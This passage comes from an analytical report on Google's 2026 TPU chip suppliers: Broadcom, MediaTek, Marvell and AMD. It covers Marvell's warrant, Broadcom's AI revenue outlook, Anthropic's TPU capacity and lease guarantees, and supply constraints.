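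Tan presented Broadcom's earlier delivery as proof of its skill and said work on MediaTek's chip had started first, but he gave no starting dates. The chip was not late by MediaTek's own schedule. In April and July, MediaTek planned production for the fourth quarter, and Tsai said on October 30 that initial shipments had begun in September, according to EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026).

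Broadcom's lead was therefore about one to five months. Broadcom was also further into volume production, and in September it expected to ship 8i to Google in large numbers by early November. This is an advantage when Google is short of chips. But MediaTek was delivering its first AI accelerator, and Broadcom had been building TPUs for about ten years, so a gap of a few months is a rather good result for MediaTek.

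## June to November 2026: Google adds more chip designers

### Broadcom's shares fall in June

Broadcom's shares fell more than 12% on June 4, the day after Hock Tan told analysts he expected Google to use other chip designers too. The investment bank Macquarie cut its rating on Broadcom to neutral, with a price target of $437. According to Awesome Capital's *Macquarie cuts Broadcom to Neutral, target to $437* (2026), the bank saw a growing risk that Google would rely less on Broadcom by designing more in-house and working with MediaTek.

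Broadcom's results and sales forecast also contributed to the fall. Its quarterly revenue of $22.19 billion was about 0.4% below analysts' forecasts, its first miss since December 2024. The shares dipped on that news, then fell much further when Tan declined to raise his $100 billion AI sales forecast, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom revenue miss stuns Wall Street, and its stock sinks after-hours* (2026). Tan made his remark about Google on the same call, so we can't tell how much the remark contributed. Several other large banks raised their price targets after the same results.

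TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026) said in its headline that Broadcom had admitted losing TPU orders, and cited Macquarie's view that Broadcom's share of the work was gradually shrinking. But in the transcript, AllMind's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, Tan does not mention any lost order and attributes Google's need for other sources to its growth. Macquarie was probably right about the share, since Broadcom used to be Google's only design partner for TPUs, but a smaller share of a much larger total could still mean higher sales.

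### What Marvell will develop

Eight weeks after that call, on July 29, Google signed a contract with Marvell for custom chips "that attach to the TPU ecosystem". In Marvell's *Form 8-K* of August 19, the company lists five kinds:

- AI inference accelerators, like TPU 8i.
- Storage controllers, which manage the reading and writing of data on drives.
- Network interface controllers, which connect a server to the data center's network.
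- Memory interface controllers, which connect processors to memory chips.
- Near-memory compute, which does some calculations beside the memory so that less data has to travel to the processor.

Only the inference accelerators could replace a TPU. Marvell did not say whether Google would call them TPUs or how many it might want.

The list fits earlier reports. In April, Briefs' *Marvell Just Became Google's Second Chip Partner* (2026) described talks about an inference TPU and a memory processing unit to work alongside TPUs, of which Google planned to make nearly 2 million. In June, Saleem's *Marvell Scores Another Win After NVIDIA CEO's Trillion-Dollar Praise* (2026) reported that Marvell would design a networking chip for a coming TPU, and that Intel would make it on its 18A or 18AP process. That would give Google at least one custom chip that TSMC doesn't make, though neither Marvell's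 filing nor the accompanying warrant mentions Intel.

Broadcom did not want most of this work. On the June call, Tan told Christopher Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald that the smaller storage and connection chips that attach to AI processors did not appeal to him, and described a business built on AI processors and the networking that links them. Network interface controllers are the exception, because Broadcom makes network cards and agreed in April to supply networking parts for Google's racks. Google had also been trying since 2022 to replace Broadcom with Marvell for these controllers.

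### How the warrant works

On August 18, Marvell gave Google a warrant, the right to buy up to 58,970,907 new Marvell shares at $206.58 each until August 18, 2033. Buying them all would cost about $12.2 billion and give Google about 7% of the company.

The $12.2 billion is the price Google would pay to exercise the whole warrant, not the warrant's value. Marvell's shares closed at $237 on August 19, according to SiliconANGLE's *Marvell shares jump 9.8% on Google chip design deal* (2026). At that price, Google would gain $30.42 a share, or about $1.8 billion in total. Marvell's *Warrant to Purchase Common Stock* (2026) also includes a formula for cashless exercise, under which Google would pay nothing and receive only enough shares to cover its gain.

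Google can't use most of the warrant until it has bought chips. Over the first year, 1,360,867 shares vest (become available to buy) regardless of purchases. The other 57,610,040 vest in 240 tranches of about 240,000 shares, one each time Marvell earns another $500 million in revenue from Google's custom chips. For the whole warrant to vest, Marvell would need $120 billion (240 × $500 million) of this revenue between August 1, 2026 and January 29, 2033.

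The warrant therefore works like a rebate that depends on Marvell's share price. The table shows Google's gain on one tranche.

| Marvell's share price | Google's gain on one tranche | Gain as a share of the $500 million spent |
|---|---|---|
| $206.58 or less | None | 0% |
| $237 (August 19 close) | $7.3 million | 1.5% |
| $329.88 (June high) | $29.6 million | 5.9% |

Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google's TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B*, which gives the figures for the June high, notes that Google's orders could push up Marvell's share price and so increase Google's rebate. Marvell was still much less generous than AMD, which in February gave Meta a warrant on up to 160 million shares at one cent each, according to 郑 (2026), in *谷歌牵手Marvell扩军TPU，北美AI芯片股权网愈织愈密*. Google gains nothing from its warrant unless Marvell's stock trades above $206.58.

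### Why $120 billion is not an order

Marvell's filing calls Google's purchases "discretionary", meaning Google decides whether to make them. If Google bought only $10 billion of custom chips, 20 tranches would vest, giving it the right to about 4.8 million shares. The remaining 220 tranches would never vest, but Google would not have broken any promise Marvell has disclosed. Futurum notes that Marvell disclosed no minimum purchase and no exclusivity. Marvell published the warrant but not the commercial contract, so the contract could contain a smaller commitment, though the word "discretionary" suggests it doesn't.

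This is a real difference from Broadcom's agreement, under which Tan says Google has committed to spending a very substantial amount.

The $120 billion is also implausibly large as a sales forecast. Google would have to spend about $18.5 billion a year for six and a half years. Marvell's revenue from all customers was $2.739 billion in its latest quarter, or about $11 billion a year, according to Futurum's *Marvell Q2 FY 2027*. Marvell's target for custom chips in fiscal 2029 is just over $10 billion, again from all customers. According to Futurum, the companies set the ceiling high enough that Google would always have another tranche to earn, which seems right.

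Under Marvell's warrant, a chip Google buys normally counts toward the total only if Google controls whether Marvell may sell it to anyone else. Marvell's standard optical and networking parts would therefore not count unless both companies agreed to include them.

On August 27, Marvell raised its revenue forecast for fiscal 2028, which ends in early 2028, from $16.5 billion to $18 billion, SiliconANGLE reported. Analysts asked why the Google deal did not add more. Management said its earlier custom-chip target already included revenue from the Google programmes through fiscal 2028, according to INDmoney. Any extra sales from the deal will therefore come mostly after that year.

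Investors still treated the contract as good for Marvell and bad for Broadcom. On August 19, Marvell's shares rose 9.85% and Broadcom's fell 4.61%. William Kerwin, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, said that the contract was a huge win for Marvell, but that Google mainly wanted more suppliers to support its growth and was not replacing Broadcom. The contract's terms support his view, since four of the five kinds of chip work only alongside an AI processor.

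### MediaTek and the ninth generation

MediaTek is a more direct rival because it works on the TPUs themselves. But it had never officially confirmed that Google was a customer, according to TrendForce's *Marvell, AMD Reportedly Shake Up Google TPU Race*, published in August. Public information about its work on the ninth-generation TPUs comes from analysts and unnamed sources, who describe two chips called Humufish and Triggerfish.

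| | Humufish | Triggerfish |
|---|---|---|
| MediaTek's reported role | Input/output and physical design, with Google designing the compute die | Google's only outside design partner |
| Memory | HBM4 | HBM4E, a faster version |
| Main difference | Base model | Two to three times the on-chip memory, plus built-in general-purpose processor cores |
| Start of production | Late 2027 | Late 2027, with volume growing through 2028 |
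| Reported volume | 4–5 million | A further 1–2 million |

Most details of Triggerfish come from a June 22 report by the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, which TweakTown's *Google taps MediaTek to build its next Triggerfish TPU chip* relayed. Kuo expects the chip to handle both training and inference, which would reverse Google's decision to split the two jobs in the eighth generation. The volume figures are the least reliable. They come from Value the Markets' *Google Partners with MediaTek for Advanced TPU Development*, which also puts Triggerfish's price 30% above Humufish's without giving either price.

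Reports use two generation names for Humufish. Counterpoint Research called it TPU v8e in April, while Wccftech's *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 “Triggerfish”* places it in the ninth generation and says v8e was its former name. The networking chip that Marvell is reportedly designing is for v8e, so it would work with MediaTek's chip rather than one of Broadcom's.

A single Humufish package would therefore involve a Google compute die, MediaTek's input/output design, TSMC's wafers and Intel's packaging. In April, Intel's newest packaging method, EMIB-T, was still being qualified for this chip. Counterpoint considers the packaging a major risk and warned that low yields or late substrates (the bases on which the dies sit) could reduce MediaTek's deliveries. If Google buys the memory itself, it would probably also bear more of the loss from failed packages than it does when Broadcom sells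 it finished chips.

Broadcom is probably working on ninth-generation chips too. Tan said in September that Broadcom was developing successive TPUs with Google for 2028 and 2029, but did not give their names or generation numbers.

### AMD and the tenth generation

In August, *Google reportedly taps AMD to design next-generation TPU* (Tom's Hardware) reported that AMD might help design one of the tenth-generation TPUs, which would have general-purpose processor cores in the same package. The claim comes from analysts at SemiAnalysis.

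The technical case for such a chip comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and learns from the result. If the task is to write a program, the TPUs generate the code, but ordinary processors usually run and score it. If there are too few of those processors, the TPUs have to wait. Google's TPU 8i systems already have one Axion processor for every two TPUs, up from one Intel processor for every four in seventh-generation systems, according to tbreak. SemiAnalysis considers a ratio of one to one best in some cases. AMD has built this kind of chip before, the MI300A, which combines ordinary processor cores and AI circuits in one package.

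This makes AMD a plausible partner but is weak evidence of a contract, because Google might not need AMD to make such a chip. Google designs its own Axion processors, and Triggerfish would reportedly have processor cores without AMD's help.

The reports also differ on what AMD's arrival would mean for MediaTek. TrendForce suggested that AMD could become a formidable rival to MediaTek. A week after the Marvell disclosure, Liu (2026) reported in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* that several companies would work on the tenth generation and that MediaTek's role would grow. Both could be true if Google orders more than one tenth-generation chip, as it did for the eighth generation.

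### How much Google designs itself

Macquarie's other worry in June was that Google would do more of the design in-house. Decent evidence suggests Google is already doing so, but only for part of the chip. Counterpoint reported that Google designed the compute die of TPU 8t, and Wccftech reports the same for Humufish. MediaTek still does the input/output work on both. Google has not announced a plan to design a whole TPU without outside help, the goal The Information reported in 2023.

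Google is also reportedly developing a more specialized chip called Frozen v2. A TPU can run many different models, but Frozen v2 would have the structure of Google's Gemini models built into its circuits. Google could still change the weights by loading a retrained model with the same structure. According to Futurum's summary of a report by The Information, Google's engineers expect the chip to produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPUs. They hope to deploy it in 2028, in smaller numbers than TPUs.

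Those are projections from two unnamed people for a chip that does not exist yet. The design also lacks the flexibility that let older TPUs run Transformers without a redesign. If Google changed Gemini's structure, the chips could become useless for new models. Futurum thinks Marvell would suit the project, but no source names a design partner for it.

### What Google saves and what it takes on

MediaTek's arrangement saves Google money mainly on memory. Under the turnkey model, Broadcom buys the HBM and adds 15% to 20% to its price, according to Counterpoint Research. For every $10 billion of memory in its TPUs, Google would save $1.5 billion to $2 billion by buying directly at the price Broadcom pays. But Broadcom may be able to negotiate lower prices than Google, and the markup pays for holding stock and absorbing some losses, so the real saving is probably smaller.

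| | Broadcom's turnkey model | MediaTek's arrangement, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of memory | Purchase price plus 15–20% | Purchase price, plus Google's own buying costs |
| Partner's margin | Earned on nearly the whole chip | Earned on a smaller part of the chip |
| Risk | Broadcom handles most purchasing and manufacturing problems | Google takes on memory purchasing and more of the coordination |
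| Speed in the eighth generation | TPU 8i entered production between May and early August | TPU 8t began shipping in September |

A markup of 15% to 20% gives Broadcom a gross margin of only 13% to 17% on the memory. The gross margin of its whole chip business was about 67% in the quarter that ended in early August and about 70% in the quarter before, according to StatementDog and AllMind. Losing the memory purchases would therefore reduce its sales by a much larger percentage than its gross profit. In a hypothetical example, Broadcom buys the memory in a TPU for $5,000 and sells it for $6,000, while everything else costs $4,000 and sells for $10,000. If Google bought the memory itself, Broadcom's sales per chip would fall from $16,000 to $10,000 (38%), but its gross profit would fall only from $7,000 to $6,000 (14%).

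Google saves much more if it also takes over high-margin design work, as it has reportedly done with the compute die of 8t. That work matters more to Broadcom than the memory does.

MediaTek's price per chip is not public, but forecasts imply roughly $5,000 to $6,250. Counterpoint expected about 400,000 chips to ship in 2026, and MediaTek has forecast $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue from this business for the year. For Broadcom, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein calculated $11 billion to $12 billion of revenue per gigawatt. If each chip needs at least a kilowatt, Broadcom earns at least about $11,000 per chip, including networking parts. These estimates suggest that Google pays MediaTek far less per chip, but they cover different chips and different amounts of work, so they don't show that MediaTek is cheaper for the same job.

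Marvell's gross margin was 58.9% in its latest quarter, compared with Broadcom's 67%, though Marvell's figure covers the whole company. According to Futurum, Marvell also accepts lower margins on custom chips than on its standard products. Marvell could probably undercut Broadcom on some parts.

### Broadcom's answer

On September 2, Tan told analysts that Broadcom had "very deep moats for any competitor to cross". He named its SerDes (the links between chips), its skill at integrating memory, and its packaging. Above all, he said, Broadcom had always taken TPUs from definition to production fastest, without a "respin", a second attempt at manufacturing a chip after engineers find a fault in the first silicon. StatementDog's transcript has "resmits" for "respin", evidently a mishearing.

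The claim about SerDes is the easiest to challenge. MediaTek probably supplied the SerDes in TPU 8t, Google's training chip, which links up to 9,600 chips in one superpod. Broadcom's circuits may well be the best, but Google would be unlikely to take that risk if it thought only Broadcom could make the links work. Marvell also has its own SerDes, as well as a link between dies that, according to Futurum, carries more than three times as much data in the same space as the industry standard, UCIe.

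Packaging technology isn't unique to Broadcom either, since Marvell has its own platform and Google can turn to Intel for packaging. Broadcom's reserved capacity is harder to match, and a rival with an equally good chip design would still need capacity to package it. A research manager at TrendForce told 郑 that Broadcom would take 22% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2026, up from 13% in 2025, and use it mainly for Google's TPUs.

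Tan's claim about respins would matter most if true, because Google is short of chips and a respin can delay a chip by months. It is also the hardest to check, because Tan did not list the chips he was counting and Google has not published a comparison of its partners. Broadcom's lead of a few months with 8i doesn't show whether he is right, because he did not claim that 8t had needed a respin. Humufish will be a harder test for MediaTek because of the new packaging.

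### Forecasts of each designer's share

Most published forecasts cover the whole market for custom AI chips, which includes chips for Amazon, Meta and others.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | April 29 | MediaTek ships 26% of custom AI server chips in 2028, second to Broadcom |
| MediaTek, cited by TrendForce | Late July | MediaTek takes 15–20% of the market in 2027, up from an earlier target of 10–15% |
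| Marvell, cited by Futurum | August | Marvell takes 20% of the market by 2028 |
| Morningstar, cited by TrendForce | August | Broadcom's expected majority of TPU work could give way to a more even split |

Only Morningstar's forecast is specifically about TPUs, and it gives no figure. Kerwin thought Google was moving to several suppliers faster than expected, but saw this mostly as a sign that the market was growing. Morningstar kept Broadcom among its top picks, with an estimated fair value of $650 a share, though Morningstar's *Broadcom* acknowledged that worries about competition for the TPU had weighed on the stock. The figures from MediaTek and Marvell are the companies' own targets, so they are probably optimistic.

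Counterpoint's forecast is more useful because it counts chips. Counterpoint expects MediaTek's shipments for Google to grow from about 400,000 in 2026 to nearly 5 million in 2028, if TSMC and Intel can package that many. At the rough price estimated above, 5 million chips would bring MediaTek $25 billion to $31 billion. Broadcom expects $230 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2028 from all its customers, including networking. MediaTek could therefore ship a quarter of the world's custom AI chips and still earn only 11% to 14% as much AI revenue as Broadcom.

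These forecasts all depend on manufacturing as well as design contracts. In November, *MediaTek, Marvell, Broadcom battle for ASIC supply through 2028* (Liu, 2026) reported that the three companies were also competing for wafers, packaging, substrates and memory. If Google chooses a cheaper designer for a TPU and that designer can't get enough parts, Google may still have to buy more from Broadcom.

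## September to December 2026: sales, supply limits and Anthropic's share

Broadcom's AI chip sales rose from $10.8 billion in the quarter when it disclosed the Google contracts to $16.7 billion in the next quarter. TPUs probably brought in most of the increase, but Google is no longer the only large buyer of TPUs. On September 2, Hock Tan told analysts that Anthropic was on track to become Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027 and remain so in 2028, according to the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*.

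### What Broadcom has sold and what it expects

| Fiscal period | AI chip revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | About $8 billion | Reported |
| Second quarter, to May 3 | $10.8 billion | Reported |
| Third quarter, to August 2 | $16.7 billion | Reported |
| Fourth quarter, to early November | $21.7 billion | Forecast |
| Fiscal 2026 | $58 billion | Forecast, raised from $56 billion |
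| Fiscal 2027 | About $115 billion | Outlook |
| Fiscal 2028 | About $230 billion | Outlook |

Custom chips accounted for nearly all of the growth in AI revenue between the second and third quarters, rising from about $6.5 billion to $12.2 billion. AI networking rose only from about $4.3 billion to $4.5 billion. Tan had expected networking's share to fall. In June he told analysts that it would probably not exceed 40% of AI revenue and that around 30% was more normal, according to MarketBeat's transcript.

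To reach $115 billion in fiscal 2027, Broadcom has to average about $29 billion a quarter, a third more than it forecast for the last quarter of fiscal 2026. The outlook for fiscal 2028 requires an average of $57.5 billion a quarter, about as much as Broadcom expected to earn from AI in all of fiscal 2026.

Broadcom's shares fell almost 2% after the September results because its forecast of $34.8 billion in total revenue for the fourth quarter was 0.7% below the $35.03 billion analysts had expected (Wheatley, 2026, *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*). On the same day, Broadcom predicted that its AI sales would double in each of the next two years.

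### What part comes from Google

Broadcom does not publish its sales to Google, and its accounts give only rough limits on them. In its report for the quarter ended May 3, Broadcom (2026) estimated that its five largest end customers together accounted for about 45% of its revenue, or $10 billion. A single distributor accounted for 42% of sales, so even a list of Broadcom's direct customers might not show how much Google buys.

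Sales of TPUs are easier to estimate than sales to Google. In the second quarter, Broadcom had not started production shipments to OpenAI or to its two unnamed custom-chip customers, so Google, Anthropic and Meta must account for nearly all of the $6.5 billion. In the third quarter, Broadcom delivered Ironwoods in high volume to both Google and Anthropic, began shipping TPU 8i to Google, and shipped OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño. TPUs probably made up most of the $12.2 billion, but Broadcom hasn't said how much came from each buyer.

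There is also no way to tell how much of the $4.5 billion in networking revenue falls under Google's Supply Assurance Agreement, because Broadcom sells switch chips to companies that don't use its custom chips.

The best guide to future sales is Tan's estimate that Broadcom will deliver tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs to Google each year. That means at least $20 billion a year, which would be about 17% of Broadcom's AI outlook for fiscal 2027 and 9% of its outlook for fiscal 2028.

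Google may since have reduced its plans for 2027. On November 20, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Google had cut about 1 million chips, roughly 20%, from that year's planned shipments of the 8i series, according to a Jiemian News report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. Most of the chips cut were a more expensive version called 8i Max, or Whalefish. Kuo expects Google to take more of MediaTek's 8t training chips instead, though the amount is not settled. That would fit Google's repeated statements that developing its most advanced models comes first when computing capacity is short.

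If each chip brings Broadcom $11,000 to $20,000, a million chips would bring in $11 billion to $20 billion, at least a tenth of the fiscal 2027 outlook. Tan said in September that demand exceeded what Broadcom could supply, so the company might not lose that much. It could offer the freed capacity to Anthropic, which wants the same chip.

### How Anthropic gets TPUs through Broadcom

Anthropic rents some of its TPUs from Google Cloud. It gets others "through Broadcom", under an arrangement that Broadcom disclosed in April alongside the Google contracts. Google, which designed the chips and decides who else may have them, is also a party to this arrangement. The companies have not disclosed what Google earns from it.

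Anthropic is deploying the first gigawatt in 2026, using chips supplied by Broadcom. Investors buy the finished racks and lease them to Anthropic for five years, and Broadcom guarantees the lease payments. The racks go into data centers linked to Fluidstack, a cloud company.

Broadcom seems to have planned a larger role at first. It wrote in its quarterly report that it had arranged for the asset manager Apollo to "take on" agreements to buy AI racks and lease them to a customer. It also warned that some large customers want it to buy whole racks and lease them out. Tan had told analysts about rack sales to Anthropic, but six months later, in June, he insisted that Broadcom was selling only chips, probably because it had handed the purchase to Apollo.

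### From 3.5 gigawatts to 16

Broadcom's figures for Anthropic grew quickly after April.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 6 | Broadcom's filing | About 3.5 gigawatts | Beginning in 2027 |
| June 3 | Tan | Another 5 gigawatts | Beginning in 2027 |
| September 2 | Tan | 5 gigawatts of TPU 8i | In 2027 |
| September 2 | Tan | A further 10 gigawatts | In 2028 |

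With the gigawatt for 2026, the September figures add up to 16 gigawatts by the end of 2028.

Neither Broadcom nor Anthropic has explained the change from 3.5 to 5 gigawatts. Tan said in June that the 5 gigawatts came from an agreement signed in April, apparently the same one for which Broadcom reported 3.5 in the filing. He may have been counting more of Anthropic's capacity. Broadcom described the 3.5 gigawatts in the filing as part of "multiple gigawatts" that Anthropic had committed to, and the rest could be TPUs that Anthropic gets from Google Cloud.

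Anthropic more likely asked for more. Tan said on the same call that customers had been coming back for extra supply over the previous few months, and that Anthropic and OpenAI needed far more than Broadcom had expected half a year earlier.

The 10 gigawatts for 2028 are clearly an addition. When Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked in September whether that number included Google, Tan said it was for Anthropic alone. But Tan said only that Broadcom had "clear line of sight" to delivering them. He was firmer about OpenAI in June, when he described its 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 as a contractual commitment.

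Even the original 3.5 gigawatts depend on Anthropic's continued commercial success. Broadcom did not define success in the April filing or say who would judge it. Presumably Anthropic can take less capacity, or take it later, if its sales disappoint. Broadcom hasn't said whether the same condition applies to the capacity it has announced since.

Tan argues that Anthropic can afford this because an AI company could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. At that rate, 16 gigawatts would bring in $480 billion a year, more than twice Nvidia's annual revenue of roughly $200 billion at the start of 2026. Anthropic would need far less than that to pay for the racks. The first tranche of financing is about $35 billion for somewhat more than a gigawatt, or $7 billion a year over five years before interest. Sixteen gigawatts on the same terms would cost about $112 billion a year, and Anthropic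 would also have to pay for electricity, buildings and staff. Some of the capacity would go to training and research, which bring in no money directly.

### The financing and the risk Broadcom keeps

On June 9, Broadcom (2026) announced a financing programme called the AI XPV Platform, with Apollo and the credit and insurance arm of Blackstone as the first main investors. The companies intend it to fund more than 20 gigawatts of Broadcom-based computing through 2028 for AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo led the first $35 billion tranche, which pays for Anthropic's gigawatt of computing in 2026.

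The programme lets Anthropic get the tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment it needs before that equipment has earned anything. Google and Meta can pay for theirs from existing profits. Tan said only two of his six customers, Anthropic and OpenAI, need this kind of help.

Broadcom took on much of the risk that the customer can't pay, for which investors would normally charge a young company a high price. On June 3, Tom O'Malley of Barclays asked about the April deal with Anthropic, which he understood to be backstopped by Broadcom's chips. Tan replied that "it wasn't backstop in that sense". Five days later, Broadcom signed a backstop agreement with Apollo covering the customer's lease payments. Broadcom's exposure, at most $29 billion, grows as the racks go into service and shrinks as the customer pays.

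Suppose all the racks start running on the same day and Anthropic owes $29 billion in equal payments over five years, or $5.8 billion a year. If Anthropic stops paying after two years, it still owes $17.4 billion. Broadcom can take over the lease and find another user, or have the racks sold. If a sale raises $7.4 billion, Broadcom loses $10 billion.

Broadcom could probably survive losing the full $29 billion. It had $24 billion in cash at the end of the third quarter and generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow that quarter. Amie Thuener, who became its finance chief in June, said such liabilities are low-risk because the AI companies are becoming more profitable and the equipment keeps its value.

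But both protections could fail together. Anthropic would be most likely to default in a slump in demand for AI computing, when used AI chips would also be hard to sell. TPUs have fewer potential buyers than GPUs because fewer companies know how to program them, though Google might want them at a low enough price.

The larger risk is that Broadcom repeats the arrangement. If it gave a $29 billion guarantee for each of 20 gigawatts, its exposure could reach $580 billion. Jack Adair, an analyst at Melius, asked in September whether later deals would carry guarantees of about that size. Thuener replied that Broadcom had nothing to announce and would decide case by case. She said that any guarantees of the equipment's resale value would be "modest".

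Broadcom may not need to guarantee as much for Anthropic in future. Tan expected Anthropic's credit to change once it went public, and Fortune reported that Anthropic filed to do so on October 26.

### Revenue per gigawatt

Broadcom's AI outlook for fiscal 2027 and 2028 totals $345 billion. Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon counted about 30 gigawatts in customers' plans for those years (10 in 2027 and 20 in 2028), which gives $11.5 billion per gigawatt. On the September call, Rasgon pointed out that a competitor, presumably Nvidia, had suggested about $40 billion per gigawatt.

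Tan explained that customers might not get all 30 gigawatts into production within the two fiscal years, so Broadcom had based its outlook on "somewhat less". He also said that custom chips cost less than half as much as GPUs, and told Rasgon, "You made my point exactly." Later on the call, however, he told Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho that Broadcom earns $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt and expects to continue doing so.

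The second explanation can't explain the whole gap, because half of $40 billion is $20 billion, well above Rasgon's figure. If Tan's range is right, most of the difference must come from the number of gigawatts.

| Revenue per gigawatt | Gigawatts that $345 billion would cover | Share of the 30 planned |
|---|---|---|
| $11.5 billion (Rasgon's calculation) | 30 | 100% |
| $20 billion (low end of Tan's range) | 17 | 58% |
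| $30 billion (high end of Tan's range) | 11.5 | 38% |

On Tan's own numbers, Broadcom's outlook allows for only 38% to 58% of the capacity its customers have planned, which is far lower than "somewhat less" than 30 suggests. The outlook also fits poorly with his statement in June that Broadcom still planned to ship 10 gigawatts in 2027. At $20 billion per gigawatt, those shipments would be worth $200 billion, compared with an outlook of $115 billion. Timing could explain only part of the difference over two years. Broadcom's fiscal year ends about two months before the calendar year, and Tan expected most of the 2027 shipments in the second half, so some of the sales could fall into the next fiscal year.

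Tan's range is plausible for Anthropic's first gigawatt. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of equipment in 2025, which matches the low end of the range if those orders cover the full gigawatt. But the orders were for complete racks, so Broadcom's own chips and networking parts would be worth less. Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at TD Cowen, said in June that Broadcom had earlier talked of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, and that this already implied far more than its forecast for 2027.

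Kuo's estimate of TPU 8i production also suggests that some of the planned computing capacity will arrive late. If the cut of 1 million chips was about 20% of the original plan, about 4 million would remain for 2027. A rough guess based on Ironwood is that each chip needs 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, including surrounding equipment, so 4 million would use 4 to 6 gigawatts. Anthropic alone is supposed to deploy 5 gigawatts of 8i that year. If Kuo's figures include Anthropic's chips, little would be left for Google.

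The most likely explanation is that customers' plans are much larger than the sales Broadcom is confident of making. Multiplying announced gigawatts by Tan's range may therefore overstate Broadcom's sales. By that calculation, Anthropic's 10 gigawatts for 2028 alone would bring in $200 billion to $300 billion, while Broadcom expects $230 billion from all its AI customers that year.

Anthropic accounts for half of the planned capacity in both years. If it also gets half of what Broadcom ships, and every gigawatt is worth the same, it would bring Broadcom about $57 billion in fiscal 2027 and $115 billion in fiscal 2028. Both figures are well above the minimum of $20 billion a year that Tan's estimate implies for Google.

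Tan expects revenue per gigawatt to stay fairly level. Each new chip costs more but also draws more power, so a gigawatt powers fewer chips. If a $15,000 chip uses one kilowatt and its successor costs $30,000 and uses two, a gigawatt of either chip costs $15 billion. In June, he told one analyst that revenue per gigawatt was relatively stable and another that it would rise with each generation as chips gained more memory and built-in processor cores.

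### What limits supply

Tan said in September that Broadcom had secured the supply it needed to meet its outlook for fiscal 2027 and 2028. Three months earlier, he had still been working on the supply for 2028. Broadcom could sell more in 2027 if it found more parts, but Tan doubted whether customers could install the extra chips on time.

The accounts support his claim about supply. By May 3, Broadcom had made $128.1 billion of binding purchase commitments, mostly for inventory, with $55.2 billion for fiscal 2027 and $72.9 billion for fiscal 2028. Its chip business had a gross margin of about 67% in the third quarter. At that margin, $345 billion of AI sales would cost about $114 billion to produce. The cost would be higher if custom chips, which have lower margins, made up a larger share of sales. Broadcom had therefore committed to buy most or all of what it needs for the two years.

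These commitments are also a risk, potentially a larger one than the guarantee to Apollo. Broadcom has to pay its suppliers even if its customers buy less. Google's commitment in dollars gives Broadcom some protection, but Anthropic's purchases depend on its commercial success. Broadcom can't easily resell a chip designed for one customer, although it can move TPUs between Google and Anthropic if Google agrees.

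TSMC made about 95% of the wafers Broadcom bought from outside factories in the first half of fiscal 2026. Broadcom warned that it generally has no long-term capacity commitments from its manufacturers, and that TSMC could give other customers priority at short notice. This warning is hard to reconcile with supply that is secure until late 2028. Broadcom may have carried it over from older reports, or the binding commitments may mainly cover memory and other parts.

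Packaging needs both substrates and capacity on TSMC's crowded CoWoS lines. Substrates are in short supply, so Broadcom plans to make its own at a Singapore plant it runs with a partner. Production is due to start in fiscal 2027, which began in November. Tan said this would address a key part of the bottleneck. When Curtis asked about alternatives to CoWoS, Tan talked only about substrates.

Two kinds of memory are scarce, and a rack needs both to run. Broadcom buys the HBM, but its customers usually have to find their own ordinary memory for the servers that feed the TPUs. Google's reported plan to buy its own HBM would move part of this problem from Broadcom to Google but would not increase the supply of memory.

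Demand for the lasers used in optical links also far exceeds what the industry can make, Tan said. Broadcom makes its own lasers, so it has more control over their supply than over the supply of wafers. Charlie Kawwas said Broadcom was more than tripling its laser capacity in a year. That expansion and the substrate plant help explain why Broadcom expected capital spending to rise from $532 million in the third quarter to $1.4 billion in the fourth.

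Power and buildings may delay deployment the most. A customer needs land, an electricity connection and a finished building before it can use any racks, and these take a long time to arrange. Tan said they determine when new capacity becomes available. Broadcom checks each customer's sites before it includes an order in its outlook, which is probably the main reason the outlook covers so much less than 30 gigawatts. In June, Tan had attributed the long lead times on orders mainly to power and buildings, and denied that a shortage of Broadcom's own components was the cause.

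These limits make a supply agreement more valuable to Google, but the agreement doesn't guarantee that Google gets every chip it wants. Google and Anthropic both want large numbers of 8i chips in 2027, and those chips come from the same factories and use the same kind of memory. Broadcom has not said which company it would supply first in a shortage.

### The autumn fall in chip shares

The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Investors were worried about the financing of AI projects, the returns on them and possible delays to data centers, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Broadcom is exposed to all three risks through Anthropic and OpenAI. If lenders become more cautious, Broadcom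 may have to offer larger guarantees or accept slower sales.

Broadcom's shares seem to have held up better than the index. They closed at $327.08 on November 30, near their 50-day average, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026). A share that had lost a quarter of its value in two months would normally be well below that average. The price was still about half of Morningstar's August valuation of $650.

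Broadcom will publish its fourth-quarter results after the US market closes on December 9, so the $21.7 billion is still a forecast. It may not give new figures for 2027 and 2028 that day, because Thuener said in September that Broadcom did not intend to update its longer outlook every quarter.

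## December 2026: how far Google still depends on Nvidia and other chipmakers

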